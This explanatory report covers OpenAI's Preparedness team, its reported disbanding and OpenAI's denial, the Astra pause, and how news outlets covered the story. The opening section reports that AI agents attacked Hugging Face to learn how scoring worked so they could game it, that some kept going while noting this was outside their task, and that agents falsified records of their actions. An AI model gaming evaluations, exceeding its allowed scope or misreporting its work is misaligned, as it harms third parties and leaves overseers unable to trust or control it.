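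The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could trick it. Within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the intended flaw. Early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test.

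Their assumption was wrong. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not solve honestly. OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898, about 22%, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and others wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task but carried on.

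The investigators also found that agents had falsified records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small trials. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

The investigation had limits, which its authors described:

- They spent six days at OpenAI and covered only 7 to 13 July.
- They could not query the research model that had led the attack.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

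Some commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, thought this was too narrow. One argued that nobody should call the work independent when OpenAI controlled access and could redact the text. Another objected that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts.

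These objections give little reason to doubt the basic numbers, which rest on message records and more than a thousand transcripts. They matter more for judging how well OpenAI managed its risks, which was the question people asked in August. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

### Had OpenAI crossed its own red line?

OpenAI gave few details at first. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day the company promised a technical report but did not say when it would publish it.

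On 25 July, Fortune published *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), which quoted three people who thought OpenAI's models might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that threshold, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the research model looked very much as if it met the criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have the required safeguards in place before continuing.

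Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, reached the same conclusion from what he called a plain reading of the framework. The model had worked by itself over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

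OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the attack unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee. On 28 July OpenAI said it would take the results to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework.

#### How good is the argument?

Johnson himself pointed out a weakness. The threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

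This only affects the first of the two ways to reach the threshold. A model also qualifies if, given a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. The Hugging Face attack is close to that description, but OpenAI could dispute whether Hugging Face was well protected enough. It is also unclear how to apply a threshold written for a model to hundreds of agents working together. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together did things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, even if it ran for a long time.

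OpenAI apparently did not place the research model at the Critical threshold, since it later called Astra the first model it had designated at that level. But on 25 July, the day of the Fortune article, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model, which was in practice the halt that the critics were asking about. It then encrypted the model and withdrew it from researchers.

The critics also complained about the safeguards for the lower High threshold. In February, Fortune had reported accusations that OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex internally without the required protections against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson now noted that the agents in the Hugging Face attack clearly could work independently for long periods.

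This complaint is harder to dismiss because it uses the condition OpenAI set. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it had not applied its public models' safeguards to all of its internal evaluations. It could still argue that a sandbox test is not the large-scale internal use the rule covers.

### The departures and the July reorganisation

At least seven senior people left their posts at OpenAI, or announced that they would, between early July and mid-August.

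| Person | Role | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | Head of applications, second to Altman | Stepped down in early July for health reasons, stayed as an adviser |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, formerly head of Mission Alignment | Resigned around 7 July |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | Reported on 10 July |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Previously led AI safety teams | Left in July |
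| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | Left in July, reported on 10 August |
| Brad Lightcap | Head of special projects, chief operating officer until April | Announced on 11 August |
| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Reported on 13 August |

Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*, published on 11 July, dates Achiam's resignation to 7 July. Bakalar had joined from Meta in August 2025 and left without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

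Dresser was OpenAI's chief revenue officer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* and Lazarus's *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (2026). CTech, the English edition of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, called her the chief financial officer, which appears to be a mistake. Fortune's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026) identified Sarah Friar as the finance chief.

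#### Why did they leave?

Axios presented the departures as part of a plan to renew the leadership. Brockman wanted to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, and one unnamed source described the exits as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. This may explain Dresser's exit, which Brockman publicly connected to a change in the business. It explains less well why the four people who had worked on safety, ethics or the company's mission left.

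The Hugging Face attack is also a poor explanation for the first departures, because Achiam's and Heidecke's were public by 11 July, nine days before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

Money may have made it easier for employees to leave. Forlini (2026) reported in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* that OpenAI had recently let employees sell shares, and that two former employees said many people had made around $10 million. Lightcap, who had joined in 2018, said he wanted to start something new and that he believed in OpenAI "more than ever".

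The departures of Heidecke and Agarwal are the most relevant to the Preparedness team. Heidecke had been head of safety systems since 2024, and his work included dangerous-capability evaluations. Agarwal had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in April 2025. Both left in or near the month when, according to the Financial Times, the team was closed.

#### Research and safety under one executive

Heidecke left as OpenAI was reorganising its safety work. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was Vice President of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), a Bloomberg summary of Wired's report.

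Chen said that safety work should be part of developing frontier models and influence decisions about them earlier. This describes embedded safety work, in which the teams that build or study models also assess their safety. Critics cited by The Next Web thought that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less power to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately.

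The Hugging Face attack supports part of Chen's argument. It happened inside OpenAI's research systems, with a model the company never meant to release, so a safety check just before a product launch would not have prevented it. But the attack also shows why independence matters. Somebody has to be able to stop a risky research run, and in June the staff on call advised that there was no need to. Under the new arrangement, the executive in charge of safety would also be responsible for any research delayed by stopping a run.

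The reorganisation kept the post of head of Preparedness, and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that it was still filled when Heidecke's exit became public. The Financial Times dated the team's reported closure to about three weeks later.

#### The planned share listing

OpenAI was also preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The Next Web reported in July that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing. Forlini wrote that the IPO could value the company at more than $1 trillion, and Lazarus wrote that people expected it in 2027.

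The Next Web connected the reported closure to streamlining before the IPO. The IPO doesn't help much in deciding who is right, because a company about to sell shares has reason both to simplify its organisation and to deny that it has closed a safety team.

### The Astra pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work on Astra. Earlier that week, its staff had said at Black Hat that the company was slowing down tests while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

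OpenAI explained the pause in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Evaluations over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and cybersecurity. These results, together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It added that Astra had not been involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

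#### What did OpenAI stop?

OpenAI paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including those in training and evaluation.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a separate pause in training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by earning rewards for successful attempts at a task. The largest planned run and many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

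OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, and said that the security changes had delayed its frontier research.

#### Did OpenAI say that Astra was Critical?

OpenAI's wording became firmer over the following weeks:

- **7 August:** OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities.
- **18 August:** Astra "may meet" the threshold.
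- **1 September:** Astra meets the threshold.

OpenAI had not said that Astra was Critical when the Financial Times published its report. On 7 August it said only that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. This affected what the Preparedness Framework required, because its rule about halting development applies to a model that has reached the threshold.

By the time OpenAI made the designation, it had restarted the large training run and judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It did not announce a complete halt to Astra's development in any of these three posts.

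#### Reactions to the pause

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that a temporary pause by one company would not keep humans in charge, and called on governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

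Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. OpenAI's posts give less support for that reading, because they justify the restrictions by what Astra could do, and the company later called Astra its most aligned model so far. But OpenAI did want more evidence of alignment before it resumed its largest run.

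#### The pause and the reported closure

The Financial Times reported that the Preparedness team closed at the end of July. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra about a week later, on the night of 6 August, using evaluations from the preceding few days. People at OpenAI were therefore still testing models against the Preparedness Framework after the reported closure, and the leadership was still acting on the results. OpenAI also announced the pause before the Financial Times published its report, so the pause cannot have been a response to the report.

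But this does not settle whether the team still existed. An intact Preparedness team could have done the evaluations, or its former members could have done them in their new positions. OpenAI's statement of 7 August refers to "internal evaluations" and "expert assessments" without identifying who did them. The Financial Times reported that the team's work was continuing in other groups, so its account is compatible with either version of the Astra decision.

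The pause in training is also harder to place in the order of events, because OpenAI dated it only to the two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It may have begun before the end of July.

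## The Financial Times report and OpenAI's denial, August 2026

The Financial Times based its report on several unnamed people, and OpenAI denied the report three days later. In both accounts, different people were in charge of different kinds of risk, but the accounts differed on whether those people still belonged to a Preparedness team.

### What the Financial Times reported

The Financial Times article most likely appeared on Saturday 15 August 2026, the date given in *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news portal, was online at 09:21 Beijing time on 16 August (02:21 in London), so a date of 17 August is too late. The Verge's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* (2026) followed later on 16 August.

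These two Chinese articles retell the Financial Times piece in the most detail. The description below relies on them and on English-language outlets that quote the paper. The two articles agree on the main points but differ on small details, such as the number of reorganisations at OpenAI in 2026, which 凤凰网科技 puts at almost six and 华尔街见闻 at almost five.

The Preparedness team took up only a small part of the article, which was mainly about unrest inside OpenAI before its planned share listing. Staff were tired of the constant reorganisations, and executives were competing for Altman's attention. OpenAI had just bought back almost $7 billion of shares from employees, and two people said that staff saw the sale as a way out.

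The Financial Times made three claims about the team:

- OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July.
- Senior employees took charge of particular subjects, including biological and cyber risks, within existing teams.
- Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, moved to a new job studying what recursive self-improvement means for safety.

#### How good was the sourcing?

According to 凤凰网科技, the Financial Times cited several people with knowledge of the matter for the closure and two for Scandinaro's move. Neither Chinese account mentions a memo or other document. The July reorganisation was better documented, because WIRED had seen the memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced it.

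Several sources are less likely than one to have misunderstood what happened, but it is unclear whether any of them had worked on the Preparedness team. Someone elsewhere in the company could have seen the team's head change jobs and wrongly concluded that the team had been disbanded.

OpenAI had answered at least some of the paper's questions, saying that it was moving at an extraordinary pace and was not afraid to reorganise, and that Fidji Simo, its former head of applications, was carrying out her advisory role as planned. Neither Chinese account includes a denial of the closure. If the Financial Times asked about the team and OpenAI did not dispute the closure, the later denial is harder to believe. But the paper may have asked only about reorganisations in general, or the two accounts may have left out an answer.

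#### Unease among the staff

The article also described anxiety about safety inside OpenAI, which the Hugging Face attack and the departures of Chloé Bakalar, Joshua Achiam and Johannes Heidecke had made worse. One person close to the company found the situation a little frightening and said it was now urgent to get this right.

CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes another describing "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". 凤凰网科技 translates this as a worry that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. The translator may have added the word "safety", but both Chinese accounts place the remark in the passage on safety staff.

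The article also included Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products". The Verge's story, by Terrence O'Brien, listed Leike among critics who had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety. But both Chinese accounts date the remark to Leike's resignation in 2024, so it is not evidence of what he thought about the events of July 2026.

The paper noted that several executives had moved to a new or vaguely defined post before leaving the company. It named Achiam, Brad Lightcap and Kevin Weil. Scandinaro had also changed posts, but The Next Web wrote that he was staying.

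### Brockman's explanation and the word "streamlining"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the Financial Times that the company's technical progress required "more robust" safeguards, so it had made adjustments to integrate research, safety and security more deeply into model development.

CTech presents this as OpenAI's explanation for closing the team. The two Chinese accounts are less clear. In both, the comment comes straight after the news of Scandinaro's move, and Brockman refers only to adjustments the company had made. He may have meant the reported closure or the July reorganisation of research and safety.

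Chen had given a similar reason for that reorganisation. In the memo WIRED quoted, he wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often.

Brockman therefore did not clearly confirm the closure. His comment does explain why OpenAI might have wanted embedded safety work.

Reports also differ on what OpenAI's "streamlining" explanation referred to. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI used the term for the break-up of the team, and Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) applied it to "staff cuts". 凤凰网科技 reported that OpenAI was explaining the recent departures of executives.

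This last version is the most plausible. Nobody appears to have lost a job when the team reportedly closed, so there were no staff cuts to explain. The day before the Financial Times report, Axios had also described the executive departures as a matter of strategy.

The difference matters for OpenAI's credibility because the company would have contradicted itself if it had called the closure streamlining on 15 August and then denied the closure on 18 August, but not if it was talking about executives.

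### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI gave the same statement to at least two outlets that had repeated the report. Engadget added it to its article at 4:21 a.m. New York time on 18 August, and The Next Web about six hours later.

An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety".

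The spokesperson did not say who led the Preparedness team, how many people it had or whether the research leaders belonged to it. The quoted statement does not mention Scandinaro. The Next Web noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

#### The three subjects

The three subjects are the Tracked Categories of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Altman had named almost the same three in December 2025, when he publicly invited applications for head of Preparedness, as Fortune (2025) reported.

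| Framework, April 2025 | Altman's post, December 2025 | Financial Times, August 2026 | OpenAI's denial, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | How to release biological capabilities | Senior staff in existing teams | Research leader under Jain |
| Cybersecurity | Helping defenders without helping attackers | Senior staff in existing teams | Research leader under Jain |
| AI self-improvement | Safety of systems that can improve themselves | Scandinaro's new subject | Research leader under Jain |

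Each of OpenAI's tracked risks had somebody in charge, which supports the company on one point but does not show that a team existed. Version 2 of the framework does not require a Preparedness team, so OpenAI could give the three categories to three unrelated groups and still follow it.

The table also suggests that Scandinaro may be the research leader for AI self-improvement, though neither the spokesperson nor the accounts of the Financial Times article make that connection. If that is right, both sides were describing the same appointment, and Scandinaro went from leading work on all three risks to leading work on one.

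This job would be narrower but not necessarily minor. SmarterX, an AI education company, had suggested that self-improvement might be the most important of the three categories. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

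#### Jain's position

Jain had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, according to WIRED, and had been interim head of safety systems since July. The Next Web reported that the company was still looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke at that point.

The spokesperson left out the word "interim" in August. OpenAI may have made the appointment permanent by then, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title.

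The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom the preparedness work reported. But the reporting line may not have been new. OpenAI's June 2026 job advertisement *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* placed the Preparedness team within Safety Systems, the department that Jain took over in July. In that case, Scandinaro would have reported to Jain for a few weeks, directly or through someone else. After Scandinaro moved, the research leaders reported to Jain themselves.

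If that is what happened, OpenAI removed a level of management, and the "existing teams" in the Financial Times' description could be other safety teams under Jain. The Next Web assumed in its original article that they were the teams building and releasing products, which would be a much bigger change. The spokesperson's statement fits the first possibility better, because the head of safety would not normally manage people in product teams.

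#### Was the head the only change?

Engadget went further than the spokesperson, writing that it "understands" that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness and that this was the only change to the team. Journalists often use this wording for information from a source they do not quote. The source was probably OpenAI, but Engadget did not say so.

If Engadget is right, the team's staff stayed where they were and none of its work moved to other teams, so the Financial Times was wrong about more than the word "disbanded".

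The Next Web wrote that the division of duties among senior staff in existing teams was not in dispute, but OpenAI confirmed only that different people led different subjects. It did not confirm that they worked in different teams or that it had reassigned anything in July.

The spokesperson did not say when the research leaders had started. If they were already running their subjects under Scandinaro before the reported closure, the two accounts could describe the same facts, and his move would have made an existing arrangement look new.

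### Was there a team to disband?

Even before the denial, it was unclear whether OpenAI had a separate Preparedness team to disband. The company had said in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams, and it may not have brought back a separate team when it hired Scandinaro in February 2026.

Two job advertisements from June 2026 suggest that it had. OpenAI wrote in the advertisement for a safety researcher that the Preparedness team was "dedicated to addressing these critical risks" and described its work in the present tense. The team measured and forecast what frontier models could do, kept safeguards on track for extreme threats, and coordinated. OpenAI offered the job in San Francisco and London.

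The other advertisement, OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Preparedness*, was for research on threats from recursive self-improvement. It shows that the subject was part of preparedness work before Scandinaro moved to it, so his new job was in a related field. The Financial Times' sources could still be right that he no longer managed the rest of the preparedness work.

Job advertisements are imperfect evidence, because companies reuse old team descriptions. But OpenAI was recruiting for a fairly new subject, and it still described Preparedness as a team less than two months before the reported closure. This makes it more likely that the Financial Times' sources were describing a real change rather than mistaking the 2025 arrangement for news.

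### What is agreed and what is disputed

| Claim | Financial Times | OpenAI's side | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandinaro no longer heads Preparedness | Yes, from two sources | Yes, according to Engadget | Agreed |
| Work on catastrophic risks continues | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| Different people lead different subjects | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| Scandinaro now works on recursive self-improvement | Yes, from two sources | No comment in the statement | Not contested |
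| The Preparedness team has ended | Yes, from several sources | No | Disputed |
| Work moved into other teams at the end of July | Yes | No comment in the statement; no, if Engadget is right | Disputed |

Neither the Financial Times nor OpenAI gave the size of the team before or after July, or named the people in charge of biological and cyber risks. They also left unclear whether anyone below Jain was responsible for all three subjects and whether OpenAI planned to appoint another head of Preparedness.

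### What would "disbanded" have to mean?

Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team depends on what defines a team, which could be its name, its head, its reporting line, or its staff and budget.

OpenAI has the better case on whether the team kept its name. It used the name on 18 August and said that the team still existed. But a company can keep a team's name after most of what the name stood for has gone, so this is the weakest of the four tests.

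The Financial Times has the better case on whether the team still had a head, because Scandinaro had moved and the spokesperson named no successor. But a team does not necessarily end when its head leaves, and this one had continued after OpenAI reassigned Mądry in 2024. In August 2026 OpenAI pointed to three subject leaders and their shared manager.

The research leaders all report to Jain, but Jain runs all of safety systems, so having the same manager does not distinguish a Preparedness team from the rest of the department. OpenAI's case would be stronger if they also had joint duties, such as preparing one combined assessment of each new model.

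**Staff and budget** would be the best test, but there is no public information about them. A team with its own employees and computing power can decide to spend a month on a threat that nobody else considers urgent. Specialists inside other teams may have to ask those teams' managers for the time. A team can also keep its name and leaders but lack the means to do its work, as the Superalignment team's trouble getting the computing power it needed shows.

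Both sides could therefore be right about the same events. Suppose that the head of Preparedness moves to self-improvement research at the end of July, and his staff continue under three subject leaders who report to Jain. The organisation chart still lists Preparedness. An employee who used to attend the head's weekly meeting might well say that the team no longer exists, while a spokesperson looking at the chart could say that it does.

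This is more likely than one side having made the story up. The Financial Times had several sources, and OpenAI's own description includes a division by subject much like the one those sources described. OpenAI had also spread preparedness work across several teams in 2025, and it described that change as a new way to govern safety rather than a disbanding.

One side may have been wrong about the staff. The Financial Times' account is misleading if the 30 people in the example still sit together and share a budget, even though the head has gone. If they have joined three separate groups with other priorities, OpenAI's denial is true only in that the team's name survives.

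### Evidence from after August

OpenAI's later publications give more information about the preparedness work than about the team. Its 1 September decision on Astra shows that it was still applying the Preparedness Framework a month after the reported closure. The Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee were still active in November, but both could operate without a Preparedness team.

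The September figures on AI agents in OpenAI's research make Scandinaro's reported subject more urgent, but they do not show who assesses its risks or whom that person manages.

Ordinary evidence would be more useful. A job advertisement written after August for a new post on the Preparedness team would support OpenAI's denial, especially if it named the manager. So would a system card that credited the team with evaluations from that autumn. A new head of Preparedness with staff in all three subjects would be even stronger evidence. An updated framework that assigned each category to a different department, with no shared group below the head of safety, would support the Financial Times report.

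## How news media in different countries told the story

The Financial Times report became international news in about two days. On Monday 17 August, eight outlets published the story in seven languages within nine hours. OpenAI's denial appeared the next morning.

The number of articles is poor evidence that the report was right, because the outlets relied on the Financial Times or on each other. None of them appears to have had its own source on the closure before OpenAI denied it. They added background, opinion and several mistakes.

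### How the story spread

A detailed account was online in China by early Sunday morning, London time. The Verge covered the story later that day. IT之家 (IT Home), a Chinese technology site, published a short version through 凤凰网科技 just after midnight, London time.

Engadget published its article at 09:45 London time on Monday. Outlets in Hungary, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and Brazil followed, and then the Spanish-language site Hipertextual published its own at 18:33.

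IT Home credited the Financial Times, but its text closely follows O'Brien's article for The Verge. O'Brien had joked in brackets that the risks included a model that could "go rogue and hack another company". IT Home reported as fact that planning for this kind of scenario was part of the team's core work. A reader could easily conclude that the team should have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI did not say which team was in charge of the test that led to it.

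The Russian technology site iXBT published *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026) at 14:43 Moscow time. The Ukrainian edition of Gagadget published much the same facts in much the same order 39 minutes later. Gagadget either worked from iXBT's text or used the same source.

Two claims became stronger in the second version:

- iXBT noted that OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which OpenAI had done in May. Gagadget wrote that OpenAI was giving assurances that its assessment system would not suffer. There is no sign that OpenAI said this in August.
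- iXBT observed that testing a model is only one layer of protection, alongside isolated test environments, network restrictions and monitoring. Gagadget listed these measures as OpenAI's strategy and added shared responsibility "instead of one dedicated department".

### The Hugging Face attack

Three outlets focused mainly on the attack. If the Financial Times' date is right, the team closed a little over two weeks after the break-in and about ten days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible.

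The Next Web, based in the Netherlands, headed one section of its article "The timing is the story." It pointed out that OpenAI slowed down its next model in August, after the team most associated with such restraint had gone in July, but acknowledged that this order of events did not prove a connection.

In its comparison, The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had found the model's cyber capabilities to be at the Critical threshold, but OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. The Next Web also wrote that a named team "owned that call" under the old structure. The Preparedness team never did, because the chief executive made the final decision.

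The Next Web was unusual in also arguing OpenAI's side. It wrote that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may have more effect. It proposed judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announced the next pause itself or left somebody else to discover it. It also asked whether anyone would still have the standing to speak up when a model reached the Critical threshold.

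OpenAI gave a partial answer on 1 September, when it announced that Astra had reached that threshold. The announcement counts in the company's favour, but it does not show whether the people who assessed Astra could have insisted on their finding if the leadership had objected.

CTech, the English edition of Israel's Calcalist, predicted that the timing would draw particular scrutiny. It also mentioned reports of similar behaviour by models from Anthropic and Meta, which made the attack look less like an accident at one company. Those reports are useful background, but they aren't evidence about what OpenAI did with its team.

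Hipertextual published the most dramatic version. In *OpenAI disuelve al equipo que evaluaba los riesgos catastróficos de su IA*, Miranda (2026) wrote that the closure came at the worst possible moment, weeks after an agent had gone mad and hacked a startup. The article appeared on 17 August, before the investigation published on 26 August found a more understandable motive for the hack.

Miranda also inferred from the Financial Times report that OpenAI would have no group devoted only to anticipating catastrophic scenarios. OpenAI contradicted this the next day. The opening sentence was more careful than the headline because it used *habría disuelto*, a verb form Spanish-language journalists use to mark a claim as unconfirmed.

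### The share listing

Other outlets put OpenAI's planned initial public offering (IPO) first. The headline of *OpenAI פירקה צוות שעסק בסיכוני AI קטסטרופליים* (2026), from the Israeli news portal Walla, opened with the words "On the way to the listing", and IT Home's headline began in almost the same way. The Verge called the closure the latest shake-up of OpenAI's safety teams as the company headed towards an IPO.

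These headlines link two events in time. Several articles went further and presented the listing as OpenAI's own reason for closing the team. The key word was "streamlining", which appeared in Engadget's original headline, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). The Next Web credited Engadget when it used the word.

The same explanation then appeared in Portuguese and Spanish. In *OpenAI desmancha equipe responsável por "conter" rebelião de IAs*, Fischer (2026) wrote for the Brazilian site Canaltech that OpenAI had described "the cut" as streamlining before the listing, and that this followed an instruction from Altman to reduce side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT. Miranda gave the same account and compared the team with Sora, the video app OpenAI had shut down some months earlier.

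OpenAI most likely used the word about departing executives. The popular explanation, that OpenAI dropped a safety team to look lean for investors, may therefore depend on wrongly applying the word to the team's reported disbanding.

OpenAI was under commercial pressure. CTech, citing the Financial Times, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $40 billion in August, against an estimated $47 billion for Anthropic. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had told shareholders that revenue from businesses had overtaken revenue from ChatGPT. These figures help explain why OpenAI might reorganise, but not why the changes would affect safety researchers rather than sales staff.

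*Feloszlatta a mesterséges intelligencia által potenciálisan okozott katasztrofális kockázatokat felmérő csoportját* (2026), an article in the Hungarian IT magazine HWSW, also began with the IPO. It described the team as the latest victim of the company's preparations but said that, unlike Sora, the team had not been cut for using too many resources. The short, openly sarcastic article listed the recent departures and then asked what could possibly go wrong without these people.

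### Closed teams and departures

Almost every longer article linked the Preparedness team's reported disbanding to earlier closures or recent exits. The Next Web cited a Business Insider count of 12 executives who had left OpenAI in 2026. Many of them had little to do with catastrophic risks, so the count is better evidence of unrest in the company than of the state of its safety work.

CTech called AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment the "predecessors" of the Preparedness team. This is wrong for Mission Alignment, which OpenAI created 11 months after Preparedness. The word also suggests that OpenAI had been replacing one safety team with another, when it had run several at the same time.

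O'Brien made a more serious mistake by presenting Jan Leike's 2024 remark as a new comment to the Financial Times. The Next Web repeated the mistake, and IT Home wrote that Leike was commenting on the latest changes. Readers in three countries therefore saw a former insider's complaint, more than two years old, presented as a new reaction.

The most careful article in this group was *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, from PCWPlus, another Hungarian site. Its headline began with "allegedly", and the text used the word twice more. The article listed the earlier closures and the departures of Bakalar, Achiam and Heidecke, but it also explained that closing the team would not automatically abolish the Preparedness Framework, on which OpenAI's rules of May 2026 still relied.

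PCWPlus considered the fate of the team less important than three other questions: who would assess the risks, how independently they could do it, and who would have the right to stop a model if tests showed serious danger. OpenAI's denial weakened this conclusion less than any other that outlets drew on 17 August, because the questions are just as relevant if the team still exists. OpenAI's statement answered only part of the first question.

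### Fear of rebellious AI

Canaltech ran the most alarming headline, reporting (in translation) that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for "containing" an AI rebellion. It put only "containing" in quotation marks, and so presented the rebellion itself as real.

Fischer's text does not match it. The opening describes a team that assessed whether models posed serious risks and developed ways to reduce them, and it reports that other teams had taken over the work. The text contains a different error. It says that Anthropic hired Scandinaro in February, but in fact OpenAI had hired him from Anthropic.

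Gagadget's Ukrainian headline described the team as the one that had been saving the world from "evil" AI. The article opened with a joke that OpenAI considered a team for preventing a digital apocalypse a thing of the past. It said the team had "officially" ceased to exist in July, although OpenAI had made no such announcement. Near the end, Gagadget suggested that the people who inherited the work probably had enough else to do. This is a reasonable worry about embedded safety work, but Gagadget was guessing, since nobody had identified those people.

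The German-language article *OpenAI löst Krisen-Team für KI-Sicherheit auf* (2026), on the financial site FinanzNachrichten, called the group a "crisis team". This is misleading because the Preparedness team tested models to find dangerous abilities early, rather than responding after something had gone wrong.

The Hugging Face attack gave some basis for presenting the story as a machine rebellion. But the Preparedness team also studied how people might misuse a model, and a headline about rebellious machines leaves this out.

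#### Did the frame depend on the country?

There is little sign that coverage followed national lines. The two Hungarian articles appeared within three hours of each other on the same day, but one was a string of jokes and the other was among the most cautious published anywhere. The two Israeli outlets also differed in emphasis. Walla led with the listing, while CTech gave more space to the Hugging Face attack.

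Gagadget, which published the story in seven languages, is the clearest example of how headlines varied. The article numbers are consecutive, which suggests that its staff prepared all seven versions together. The Russian headline matched the Ukrainian one about "evil" AI. The English, German and Spanish headlines described the team as the third safety team closed in two years, while the French one reported only that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The Polish headline asked whether the closure would make AI any safer. Editors seem to have chosen each headline to attract that edition's readers.

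### What the articles included and left out

The choice of frame affected which facts readers received.

| Outlet | Hugging Face attack | Share listing | Recent departures | Work continues in other teams | Preparedness Framework still applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CTech | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IT Home | Only as a hypothetical case | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
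| HWSW | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PCWPlus | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| iXBT | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gagadget | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The outlets that gave the most background on OpenAI's troubles did not mention that its safety rules were still in force, and those that mentioned the rules left out the attack and the IPO. HWSW and iXBT based their articles on the same report, but a reader of HWSW would have been far more worried.

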